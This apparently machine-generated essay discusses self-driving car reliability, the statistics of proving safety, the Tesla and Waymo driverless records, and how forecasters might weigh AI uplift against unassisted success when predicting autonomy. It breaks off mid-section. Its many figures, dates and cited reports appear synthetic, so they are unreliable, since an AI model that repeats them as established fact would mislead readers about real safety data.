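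Some rare situations are new combinations of ordinary things. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross and then go. But if a construction worker is holding the sign, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". A car's software may have been trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning to distinguish these two situations.

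Engineers can estimate how often a car will meet kinds of hard situations they haven't seen yet. If they log 1,000 hard situations, sort them by kind, and find that 200 are of a kind that appears only once, then about one in five of the next hard situations will be of a new kind. This is called the Good–Turing estimate. It works because any situation in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 999. It would then be of a new kind only if none of the others were of the same kind, which is true of 200 of the 1,000.

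How often a car meets a new kind of situation depends on how finely engineers sort situations. If they treat every cyclist as a separate kind, almost every situation will count as new. A new kind of situation doesn't necessarily cause a crash, since the car may handle it, as people usually do.

With more driving, engineers remove common faults quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose a car has ten common faults, each causing a failure once every 10,000 miles, and 10,000 rare faults, each causing one every 100 million miles. Suppose also that engineers permanently fix every fault the first time it appears.

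| Miles of testing | Common faults fixed | Rare faults fixed | Average distance between failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 900 miles |
| 100,000 | practically all | 0.1% | 10,000 miles |
| 10 million | all | 10% | 11,000 miles |
| 100 million | all | 63% | 27,000 miles |
| 230 million | all | 90% | 100,000 miles |

The first 100,000 miles make the car eleven times as reliable, but the next tenfold improvement takes about 230 million miles. After a few million miles, the car would be barely more reliable than it was at 100,000, even though extrapolating from the early progress would predict a nearly perfect car.

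Engineers can sometimes fix many faults at once, for instance by fitting a better sensor. But *What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that rare problems tend to differ in kind, so fixing one doesn't fix the others. A fix may also fail. Koopman cites a report that a school district tried to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses, but it didn't work. Koopman warned in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) that repeatedly driving cars and fixing their failures might never make them acceptably safe if the tail is heavy enough.

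A car doesn't have to recognise every rare situation if it can detect that something is unfamiliar and then stop safely or call for help. Koopman says that companies now rely on remote assistants for that help, but that machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in the situations where they should call for it.

### How many miles prove that a car is safe

Suppose a car's true rate of fatal accidents is F per mile. Its chance of driving n miles without one is

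(1 − F)ⁿ ≈ e^(−Fn).

This chance falls to 5% when Fn is about 3. After n miles without a death, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3/n.

In 2013, 1.09 people died per 100 million miles of American driving. To show that a driverless car is at least that safe, a company needs about 275 million miles without a death. Kalra and Paddock calculate that 100 test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover this distance. By March 2026, Waymo's much larger fleet had driven about 221 million miles without a human driver.

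A safe fleet can easily fail this test. Over 275 million miles, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would cause three deaths on average and have only a 5% chance of causing none. Even a fleet ten times as safe would have a 26% chance of causing at least one. After one death, the distance needed for the same confidence rises to about 435 million miles.

Showing that a car is somewhat safer than human drivers takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock find that if the car's true death rate is 20% lower than human drivers', a company needs about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 100 test cars would take about 500 years to drive that far.

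The required mileage also changes with the human death rate. The American rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and was 1.19 in 2024, according to Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error*. At the 2024 rate, the requirement drops from 275 million miles to 252 million. In the email discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Koopman (2025) points out that every software update could invalidate earlier experience. A company that had to restart its count after each update would never reach the total.

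That would be too strict, because an update usually doesn't change most of the car's behaviour, and companies have other evidence of safety before they start. Another contribution to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* instead considers how much safe driving adds to engineers' existing confidence. But strong claims are still hard to prove this way, and the answer depends heavily on that initial confidence.

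### Learning from less serious accidents

Companies can learn how safe a car is sooner from accidents that happen more often. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car must drive 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers in terms of injuries. The same test for reported crashes takes 1.6 million miles, which 100 test cars could drive in a month.

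Insurance claims also accumulate quickly because many of them concern minor damage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes research on Waymo that found substantial reductions in claims over just 3.8 million miles. Waymo reported a statistically significant reduction in injury crashes after 5.4 million driverless miles in Atlanta. A typical driver would have had only about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries over that distance. A car no safer than that driver would have about a 30% chance of having none, so a record without such crashes would have been very weak evidence that Waymo's cars were safer.

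But common crashes are an imperfect guide to fatal ones. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) reports that on American city roads with speed limits up to 45 miles an hour, rear-end collisions make up 34% of crashes but only 5% of fatal ones. Vehicles striking pedestrians or cyclists make up 2% of crashes and 33% of fatal ones. A car that avoided every rear-end collision but hit pedestrians and cyclists twice as often would have 32% fewer crashes and 28% more fatal ones.

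That car is invented, but real driverless cars also have a different mix of crashes from human drivers. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison over 56.7 million miles of Waymo driving in which collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. A drop in crashes or insurance claims therefore doesn't show that deaths fall by the same percentage.

### Why supervised miles don't settle it

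Self-driving cars can cover many miles with a safety driver before anyone risks removing the driver. Suppose one drives a million miles without crashing, and its safety driver takes over 100 times. Without the driver, the car could have covered the whole distance safely if none of the takeovers prevented a crash, or crashed once every 10,000 miles if they all did.

Human drivers have about two reported crashes per million miles. To compare the car with human drivers, engineers need to know whether more than about two of the 100 takeovers prevented a crash, which they can't determine from the clean record.

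Drivers of privately owned cars also choose where to use driver assistance. Suppose a system driving alone would crash once every million miles on motorways and once every 50,000 miles on city streets. If owners used it for 90% of their miles on motorways and 10% on city streets, it would crash about once every 345,000 miles, even if they never stepped in to prevent a crash. A driverless taxi with the same software that drives half its miles in cities would crash about once every 95,000 miles.

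A supervised car's crash rate depends on both the car and its driver. If a car makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 99% of these mistakes, it crashes once every million miles. A car that makes a dangerous mistake every 100,000 miles, with a driver who catches 90% of them, has the same crash rate. Without their drivers, the second car would crash a tenth as often as the first.

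### Counting disengagements

When a safety driver takes over, engineers call it a disengagement. From 2014, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements caused by technical failures or other concerns. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, put the rate in the 2021 reports at about one per 50,000 miles.

These counts were a popular measure of progress, but they depend heavily on what companies tell their drivers. Suppose two companies have identical cars. One tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and the other tells them to wait until a collision looks likely. The more cautious company will report many more disengagements. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) warned in *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) that the reports were not designed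 for comparing companies.

California has now dropped disengagement reports. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they gave no meaningful insight into safety because they included precautionary and routine takeovers. The new rules instead require reports of system failures, hard braking and "immobilizations", in which a driverless car gets stuck and needs a person to move it. Immobilizations are especially useful for judging autonomy because a stuck car needs human help even if it has hurt nobody.

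If a company keeps its roads, drivers and instructions much the same, a falling disengagement rate can still show that its cars need less help. To learn how dangerous the cars would be without any help, the company has to work out what would have happened after each takeover.

### Simulating what the driver prevented

Waymo uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what its cars would have done if a human operator had not taken over. Schwall and colleagues took every disengagement from 6.1 million miles driven around Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. They ran the car's software on the recorded sensor data to simulate the few seconds after each disengagement.

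Other road users might also have behaved differently. Suppose a car starts to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, so the operator takes over and speeds up again. The driver behind never brakes. If the simulation replays that driver's movements while the car keeps slowing, the car gets hit from behind, though the driver would probably have braked. Schwall and colleagues therefore used a model of human reactions to predict how another road user would have responded whenever the simulated car overlapped with them.

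More than 99.9% of the disengagements led to no contact in simulation, but the remaining 27 did. Waymo's cars also had 20 actual contacts, including one in 65,000 additional miles with nobody behind the wheel. Five of the eight most serious events, in which an airbag inflated or probably would have, were simulated, so a count of actual accidents alone would have missed most of the serious cases.

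The raw number of disengagements would have been even more misleading, overstating the number of likely collisions more than a thousandfold.

The simulations depend on assumptions about how other people would behave. In one case, a car was driving the wrong way late at night. The researchers assumed that its driver was drunk, exhausted or otherwise impaired and would not swerve, so the simulation ended in a head-on crash with Waymo's stationary car. A more alert driver might have avoided the crash. Waymo's models also gave only one response to each situation, although real people's reaction times vary. Schwall and colleagues call the results "informative, but not definitive".

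They simulated each disengagement with the software the car was running at the time, because newer versions had been developed using those same events and would have looked better than they were.

Counterfactual simulation can show what would have happened if the human supervisor hadn't taken over, but not how the car would handle situations it never encountered. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about 0.07 deaths in 6.1 million miles, so even perfect simulations of this driving would reveal little about how often the car would kill someone.

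### The march of nines

Karpathy describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines", from a demonstration that works 90% of the time to 99%, 99.9% and so on. "Every single nine is the same amount of work," he says. He estimates that his team at Tesla got through "maybe three nines or two nines" in five years.

Suppose a car "works" if it completes a ten-mile trip without a reported crash. Human drivers do this about 99.998% of the time, which is 3.7 nines beyond a demonstration that works 90% of the time. At Karpathy's pace, adding those nines would take six to nine years. Matching people at completing the trip without a death would take about six nines beyond the demonstration, or 10 to 15 years. These times are only illustrations, because most failures in a demonstration are much less serious than a crash.

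The evidence that each nine takes the same work is weak. Karpathy is unusually well placed to know, but he is speaking from memory and says "I don't know what it is" about the number of nines. He also doesn't say whether he measures work in engineers' time, money or miles.

Each additional nine of reliability seems unlikely to take the same number of miles. If a car's failure rate is inversely proportional to the total distance it has driven, each nine takes ten times as many miles as the one before. Liu and Feng similarly argue that the cost of handling safety-critical events rises significantly as they become rarer, though their chart is an illustration, not a measurement of any company's costs.

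Each extra nine of reliability could still take the same amount of time if the fleet grows fast enough, and the same amount of work if engineers get better at finding the useful moments in their data. Liu and Feng show that when only one sample in a million is informative, learning from all the data can be at least a million times noisier than learning from the informative samples alone. Discarding the rest would greatly reduce the noise, but engineers first have to recognise which moments matter, including near misses that the car handled well.

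Properly testing the march of nines would require data on how often unsupervised cars fail, measured the same way on similar roads over many years, and on the effort behind each improvement. Disengagement counts can't provide this because a company can change them by giving its drivers different instructions. For now, the equal-work rule is a useful warning against extrapolating from demonstrations, but a poor basis for predicting when cars will drive alone.

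The lesson from self-driving cars may also apply differently to other kinds of AI. Patel suggests that self-driving teams spent much of their time building basic perception and common sense, which today's general-purpose models already have. Karpathy isn't fully convinced, because those models still have many gaps. He thinks important software resembles driving because one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data, though he agrees that software is far easier to change and deploy than cars. If Patel is right, a new AI worker might start with more nines of reliability than early self-driving cars had, but a forecaster still wouldn't know how long the next nine would take.

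## The record of supervised and driverless cars

Two American companies, Tesla and Waymo, have taken nearly opposite approaches to building driverless cars. Tesla sold driver assistance to ordinary car owners and kept improving it, hoping it would eventually need no supervision. Waymo gave up on driver assistance early and built a taxi to run without a driver. Their records are a small but useful test of whether success with supervised driving leads to success with driverless cars.

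### Two routes to an empty driver's seat

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project. In the early 2010s Google let some employees try a driver-assistance system on their motorway commutes, but dropped the idea when the employees stopped watching the road. Waymo still put trained operators in its test cars, but only as a step towards removing them. Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles with no human driver from 2020 to the end of June 2026.

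Tesla has sold driver assistance since the mid-2010s. In April 2019 its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis (self-driving taxis) would be on the road in 2020. Mind Matters (2020), an opinion site, describes how Musk then weakened his definition of "full self-driving" until it meant only that a car might complete a trip without interruption. Tesla still told drivers in the software's release notes to keep their hands on the wheel.

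Tesla's taxi service opened in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front seat to monitor it. Tesla later moved the monitors to a car following behind, then replaced them with staff who can occasionally control a taxi remotely (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*). The service was still small in mid-2026. Electrek reported that Tesla had authorisation for 42 driverless cars in Texas, compared with Waymo's 577. Robotaxi Tracker, a crowdsourced project, recorded only 31 Tesla taxis on the road in a week, 14 of them unsupervised.

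The service then grew very quickly. In August all 170 Austin rides that the project logged over two weeks had no monitor on board, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s Austin robotaxis are now fully driverless, tracking shows*. Tesla announced its millionth unsupervised mile in early September, when Waymo was advertising more than 200 million. By December the gap was much smaller:

| | Tesla | Waymo |
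|---|---|---|
| Total driverless miles | 1 million (early September), up to 10 million (early December) | 271 million (end of June) |
| Driverless miles per week | 0.56 million (mid-October), about 1.6 million (early December) | 3.9 million (average, April to June) |
| Cars | more than 1,300 (December) | nearly 4,000 (June) |
| Area served | mostly Texas and Florida | 15 metropolitan areas (November) |

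Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't say whether its 10 million "autonomous" miles included supervised ones. Other figures suggest that most were driverless. Tesla's fleet was covering about 230,000 miles a day by December, nearly three times as many as a month and a half earlier, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). If the daily figure counts only cars without monitors and growth since September was fairly steady, the driverless total would be 9 to 10 million miles.

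Musk has claimed victory over Waymo in Austin, where Tesla drove 438,000 driverless miles in one week of October. Lambert (2026) notes in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo's figure of 406,000 was its weekly average for April to June. Nationally, Waymo's spring average was seven times Tesla's best week at the time, but only about 2.4 times Tesla's weekly rate in early December. Waymo may also have grown since the spring.

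### The "false summit"

In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026), Waymo argued that improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone is a "false summit", a peak that looks like the top only from below. Waymo said a system matures only when it is solely responsible for driving, because human supervisors can help it through unfamiliar situations without realising it. For example, a car might hesitate at a confusing junction until its driver presses the accelerator. The log would show a brief takeover, but without the driver the car might have blocked the junction.

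Waymo doesn't name Tesla, but Electrek's *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla’s self-driving* interprets the argument as a criticism of Tesla's whole strategy. Waymo also has a commercial interest in making this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt favour a company with a long head start, and that rapid advances in AI could still prove there is a faster way.

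Tesla's case for learning from supervised driving is mainly about scale. About 1.1 million customers have its most advanced driver-assistance system. If each used it for ten miles a day, Tesla could learn from 11 million miles a day, nearly three times what Waymo drives in a week. A situation that arises once every 100 million miles would turn up about every nine days in Tesla's data and every six months in Waymo's. Drivers also help identify hard moments by taking over.

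Waymo is right that supervised miles can't show how safe a car would be without its driver, for the reasons given in the previous section. But its claim that driver assistance can't develop into driverless operation looks weaker after Tesla's growth since August. That growth came within months of Tesla having only 14 unsupervised cars, so the small number was not proof that its approach had failed.

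In August, however, the drivers of privately owned Teslas were still legally responsible for the cars. Tesla's taxis keep to limited areas and have remote staff, as Waymo's do, so some of the progress may come from choosing easier conditions and adding remote help.

The safety of Tesla's taxis is also unclear. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles in Austin, or about one every 57,000 miles, mostly from when employees were on board. Tesla's own figure for human drivers is one minor collision every 229,000 miles. The comparison is unfair to Tesla, because robotaxi companies must report even slight contact. Of Waymo's reported single-vehicle and vehicle-to-vehicle collisions, 41% changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile an hour. Excluding the same share of Tesla's crashes would still leave one about every 97,000 miles.

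That record is now old. In July Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents" in 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*), but "notable" is hard to compare with anything. Ten million miles would allow a better test. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles and that its own cars have 0.52. Over ten million miles on similar streets, that would be about 32 injury crashes for human drivers and 5 for Waymo. An independent comparison could probably show which rate Tesla's cars are closer to. It would show much less about serious injuries, because human drivers would have only about 1.7 serious-injury crashes over the same distance.

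### How Waymo compares with human drivers

The newest peer-reviewed comparison of Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers covers 56.7 million miles. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published it in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They compared the crashes Waymo had reported to the federal regulator with police records from the same counties, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drove most. This matters because human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix.

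*Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports that their earlier study, over 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes. The larger study sorted crashes into eleven types and found significantly fewer single-vehicle injury crashes, in addition to the large drop at intersections.

Waymo now applies the same methods to all 271.3 million miles:

| Crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
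|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Any injury, vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Any injury, one vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The expected number of injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so even a large error in it wouldn't change the conclusion.

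An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Researchers read descriptions of driverless crashes, judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and compared Waymo's rate over about 50 million driverless miles with the rate for 222 billion miles of human driving. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall, but only 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

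Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the IIHS result, because IIHS also counted crashes that hurt nobody. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentions another possible reason for the difference, which is that driverless taxis often travel empty and so have fewer people in them to injure.

Together, these studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on the city streets where they operate. They are weak evidence about deaths, which are too rare to compare reliably over 271 million miles. The studies also can't show how the cars would do in heavy snow, which is rare in the cities studied, or on freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes.

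### Help from a distance

When a driverless Waymo can't determine how to proceed, it can stop somewhere safe and send remote staff a question, often multiple-choice. The staff never drive the car remotely, according to a company statement quoted by The Autopian. In early 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote operators and at least 2,000 cars, or roughly 30 cars per operator.

A taxi that needs a remote operator's help at a confusing junction isn't fully autonomous on that trip, by the strict definition used here. But this help is very different from the supervision of a driver, who has to watch the whole time and may notice a danger that the car has missed. A remote operator can help only if the car requests it, and mistaking a closed lane for an open one wouldn't trigger a request.

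### Why Waymo left the freeways

Waymo extended its service to freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in 2025. On 18 May 2026, some of its cars drove into active construction zones. Waymo paused its freeway service and in June filed a recall report that described more than a dozen such incidents. It updated the cars' software to handle construction and emergency closures better. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) reported at the end of July that the cars were about to return.

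On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the California DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on the state's freeways. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026).

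The main cause was therefore that the cars made the same kind of mistake again after Waymo tried to fix it. The DMV said the incident with the police also contributed (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). Waymo says the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

The ban covers only California, but Waymo also suspended its freeway service in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that the company kept serving city streets and testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants evidence that the cars can reliably handle construction zones and emergency vehicles before it lifts the restriction, and has given no date for lifting it.

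An attentive driver would probably have handled each of these incidents with an ordinary takeover. The incidents also wouldn't have appeared in Waymo's crash comparisons, because nobody crashed and the comparisons exclude freeways. Even so, Waymo, the company with the most driverless experience, went back to using supervisors on freeways.

Waymo's cars also have a separate onboard system that checks each planned path and can block one that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. This system resembles the software checkers described earlier, but it needs an accurate picture of the road. If the main system and the checker both classify a closed lane as open, the checker may approve a path into it.

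### Forecasts and bets

In 2016 the AI researcher Paul Christiano thought there was a 60% chance that people would be able to hail self-driving cars in ten American cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen bets on this at even odds and lost them. He later thought that a forecast of 30% to 40% would have been reasonable, and that 10% would have been about as bad as 60%.

Christiano's experience is a counterexample to the common story that everyone was too optimistic about self-driving cars. Most experts he consulted thought even odds were too generous, including the three who worked on the technology. When he lost, he gave a new median estimate of two and a half years, or about January 2026, for self-driving cars to reach ten of the fifty largest American cities. Waymo was in 15 metropolitan areas by November 2026. At least ten of those areas probably contain one of the fifty largest cities,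 in which case his new estimate was at most about ten months too early.

The journalist Timothy Lee was right to be cautious about Tesla. In spring 2024 he tried its driver assistance for 45 minutes and had to correct it twice. Writing in Understanding AI, he predicted that fans who expected a driverless taxi service soon would be disappointed. Tesla opened its service about a year later with human monitors in the cars, and took roughly another year to remove them from all tracked rides in Austin.

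But poor results with supervision could also have made a forecaster too pessimistic. Fortune (2025) reported crowdsourced data in which drivers had to make a critical intervention about every 340 miles just before the Austin service began. An American driver is in a police-reported crash about every 300,000 miles, according to figures from Waymo. (The earlier figure of 530,000 miles counts each crash once, however many cars are in it.) Driverless Teslas could match that rate only if no more than about one in 900 of those interventions had prevented a crash. They were carrying passengers all over Austin about a year later, though a forecaster might reasonably have concluded from the intervention data that they were many years away.

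The software may have improved greatly, or the taxis may have had easier routes than the customers who supplied the data. Many of the interventions may have been unnecessary. Tesla may also have removed its monitors before the cars were as safe as human drivers. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Some critics still deny that anyone has solved self-driving. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* cites Karpathy's view and the failure of Cruise, which was once valued at $30 billion and had 400 self-driving prototypes in San Francisco. Its owner, General Motors, ended the robotaxi project in December 2024 and moved what remained into driver assistance. Cruise, like Waymo, had switched from early work on driver assistance to driverless taxis, so Waymo's success doesn't show that this approach usually works.

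Waymo's cars now drive millions of miles a week without anyone at the wheel, so it would be misleading to say that driverless cars never arrived. They came later than many investors hoped, and only to some roads in some cities. The critics are right that driving is not solved if "solved" means that a car can drive wherever and whenever a person can.

### Whether driving is a fair comparison

Christiano warned against assuming that the need for reliability will hold back other kinds of AI as much as it held back self-driving cars. Most driving is easy, but in rare dangerous moments a driver must react correctly with no time to reconsider. Software engineers can think carefully, write tests and revise their work before anyone uses it.

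Suppose an AI makes a harmful mistake in one of every hundred changes to a program. If tests catch 95% of these mistakes and a trial release to a few users reveals 90% of the rest, only one change in 20,000 does widespread harm. The AI still makes mistakes at the same rate, but the company has two chances to stop each one.

Karpathy's worry about leaked personal data still applies, though. In the example, the trial release would do little to help a user whose medical records leaked during it. Tests and revision help with faults that someone can find and reverse in time, such as a broken menu, but much less with faults that immediately do permanent damage.

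The two arguments seem right about different kinds of software. An AI that drafts code for an internal tool has much more room for error than one that can change a hospital's live database. Driving is a reasonable guide to the database work but probably too pessimistic a guide to the drafting.

Human performance also sets a different standard in each field. A car must compete with drivers who go hundreds of thousands of miles between reported crashes. Skilled professionals failed about half of their attempts at METR's longer tasks, so an AI might match them there while being far less reliable than a car would need to be. Matching them wouldn't make its work safe to use unchecked, but an employer might accept the same failure rate from an AI as from a contractor.

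### What driver assistance predicted

The popularity of a company's driver assistance was a poor predictor of its progress toward driverless cars. Tesla's driver assistance was by far the most popular, but Waymo, which sold none, had driven more than 200 million driverless miles when Tesla reached its first million. The roads where driver assistance became popular were also a poor guide to where driverless service would start. Drivers mostly took it up on freeways, which have clear lanes and few pedestrians, but Waymo opened its driverless service on city streets years before it took passengers onto freeways, and it has since had to withdraw from freeways twice.

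Despite these mismatches, progress in driver assistance had some value as evidence. Tesla's taxis grew out of its driver-assistance software, and the same advances in AI helped both companies. But the popularity of driver assistance gave little indication of when anyone could remove the driver. Musk's 2019 forecast was much too early, and someone relying on the 2025 intervention data could easily have predicted a date much too late.

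One industry with two leading companies is too little evidence to predict how long the gap between assistance and autonomy will be elsewhere. If Cruise had survived, or if Tesla had fitted more sensors or removed its monitors a few years earlier, the lesson might be quite different. The lesson that applies most safely to other work is the need to test a system without its supervisor, under the conditions in which people will use it.

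Driving is also an unusual test of uplift, because driver assistance barely raises a taxi driver's output. The driver still has to sit in the car and watch the road for the whole trip, so checking the software takes as long as driving, and the gain can't exceed a factor of 1 however good the software is. Output per person therefore hardly changes for years and then jumps when the cars no longer need drivers, because one remote operator can support about 30 cars (not counting the people who clean and charge them).

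A taxi company saves on wages only by removing the driver, but supervised AI can save an office a lot of time long before it is reliable enough to work alone. An office that has already doubled its output this way has less reason to hurry toward full autonomy.

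## How much weight a forecaster should give each signal

The success of driver assistance was weak evidence that driverless cars were coming. Forecasters can express the strength of evidence as a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable an observation is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will write an office's reports with full autonomy within two years. The office then announces a large productivity gain from AI assistance. The forecaster would expect such an announcement 80% of the time if full autonomy is coming within two years and 50% of the time if it isn't, since an editor can get a lot of help from an AI that is far from ready to work alone. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6.

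The forecaster then updates the odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

A 30% chance means odds of 30 to 70, or 0.43. Multiplying by 1.6 gives odds of 0.69, which is a probability of 0.69/1.69, or 41%.

Suppose the office picks reports at random from its real workload and has AI write them without human help, instead of announcing a productivity gain. The forecaster thinks a high success rate is five times as likely if autonomy is near as if it is not.

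| Observation | Chance if autonomy is near | Chance if it isn't | Likelihood ratio | New forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High uplift | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 41% |
| Low uplift | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 15% |
| High unassisted success | 60% | 12% | 5 | 68% |
| Low unassisted success | 40% | 88% | 0.45 | 16% |

A forecaster who would raise their forecast after a high uplift must also lower it after a low one. In this example, the fall is larger than the rise. But if checking a report took as long as writing it, uplift would be low whether or not autonomy was near, so a low figure would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

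A large increase can also have a likelihood ratio close to 1. The median OpenAI researcher's spending on agents rose 48-fold in six months, but spending could easily rise that much while the agents still need a lot of supervision.

### Signals that share a source

If the office reports both a high uplift and a high unassisted success rate, the forecast should stay close to 68%. An AI that writes most reports well without help will almost certainly speed up the editor too, so the uplift adds very little once the forecaster knows the success rate. Multiplying 1.6 by 5 would raise the forecast to 77%, but that would be right only if the two observations were independent under each hypothesis.

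The same mistake is easy to make with several reports about one model. If three offices use the same AI and the first reports a high uplift, the forecaster should expect the other two to do so whether or not autonomy is near. If each of those two reports has a 95% chance when autonomy is near and a 90% chance when it isn't, all three together raise the forecast from 30% to only 43%. Multiplying the odds by 1.6 for each report would raise it to 64%.

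Published measures also overlap. METR warns that its 80% time horizons are not fully independent of its 50% horizons, because both come from a curve with only two adjustable parameters. A forecaster who sees both horizons double therefore learns little more than from seeing one double.

In August, Kokotajlo predicted the date of an automated coder from three trends: coding uplift, time horizons and AI companies' revenue. According to Lifland and colleagues, he was struck that they gave nearly the same date "independently" and became somewhat more confident. The agreement has some value, because staff who exaggerate their own uplift don't raise revenue by doing so. But all three trends depend on the same AI models, and Kokotajlo chose the parameters for all three methods. If AI is much better at supervised work than at working alone, both uplift and revenue could make autonomy look closer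 than it is.

### Uplift as a symptom and as a cause

Uplift rises as AI becomes more capable, so it is weak evidence of how close autonomy is. It can also make autonomy arrive earlier, because if AI speeds up AI researchers, they build better AI sooner. This is true even if the researchers' uplift is a poor guide to how far away autonomy was.

Suppose full autonomy in some job would take six more years of AI progress at the historical rate. If AI makes that progress 1.7 times as fast, full autonomy would take about three and a half years. If it were 20 years away at the historical rate, the same acceleration would reduce that to about 12. A forecaster who knows only the acceleration can't tell which case applies, but should expect an earlier date than the historical rate implies in both.

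Only some productivity gains from AI assistance help improve AI itself. Making customer-support agents faster does little to improve AI, except by bringing in revenue that AI companies can spend on research.

Cotra points out that productivity gains from AI must keep growing to sustain a faster pace of progress. If AI made every researcher twice as productive and then stopped improving, progress would speed up for a while and then slow again, because easy ideas would run out sooner while laboratories kept hiring people at about the old rate.

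When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it thought Anthropic's staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's sample size and framing. But METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

### METR's simplified model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, uses uplift in both roles. The model assumes that AI has automated a fraction f of AI research tasks, and that those tasks now take almost no time. Amdahl's law then gives

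uplift = 1 / (1 − f).

Kwa's guess that uplift was between 1.33 and 2 in January 2026 implies that AI had automated 25% to 50% of the work. Uplift is a symptom of automation in this sense, but it is also a cause, because researchers then put all their time into the remaining tasks, which speeds up research, improves AI and raises the automated share further.

The automated share rises with "effective compute", E, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently AI uses it. It follows an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it:

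f / (1 − f) = (E / E₅₀)^v,

where E₅₀ is the level at which AI automates half the work, and v controls how quickly better AI turns into more automation.

The left side of this equation equals uplift minus one. So if effective compute grows at a steady rate, uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate, as in the simple model that Lifland and colleagues used in August. The two models differ in how fast it doubles. In Kwa's model, effective compute initially grows about 13-fold a year, so uplift minus one doubles every 5 to 14 months with the values of v that Kwa considers plausible. Kokotajlo's estimate of five months is at the fast end of that range.

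The endpoints also differ. Kokotajlo's was an uplift of 20, while Kwa's was automating 99% of the work, which means an uplift of 100. Kwa's median simulation reaches that point in 2032.

A forecaster using this model needs to know how fast uplift is growing more than how high it is. At a doubling time of about nine months, in the middle of Kwa's range, starting from an uplift of 1.33 instead of 2 delays the finish by 15 months. But starting from 2, the journey to 100 takes less than three years if uplift minus one doubles every 5 months and more than seven if it doubles every 14. (These figures ignore the feedback from faster research and the slower growth in computing power that Kwa expects after 2029.)

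Kwa still prefers uplift to time horizons as a signal. In the AI Futures Project's more complicated model, one assumption about whether horizon growth will keep accelerating could move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. But even 99% automation is not full autonomy, because people still do the last 1%, and the model assumes they always will.

### The AI Futures Project's November update

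*Q3.5 Timelines Update* combines several methods of predicting when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues use uplift differently in each:

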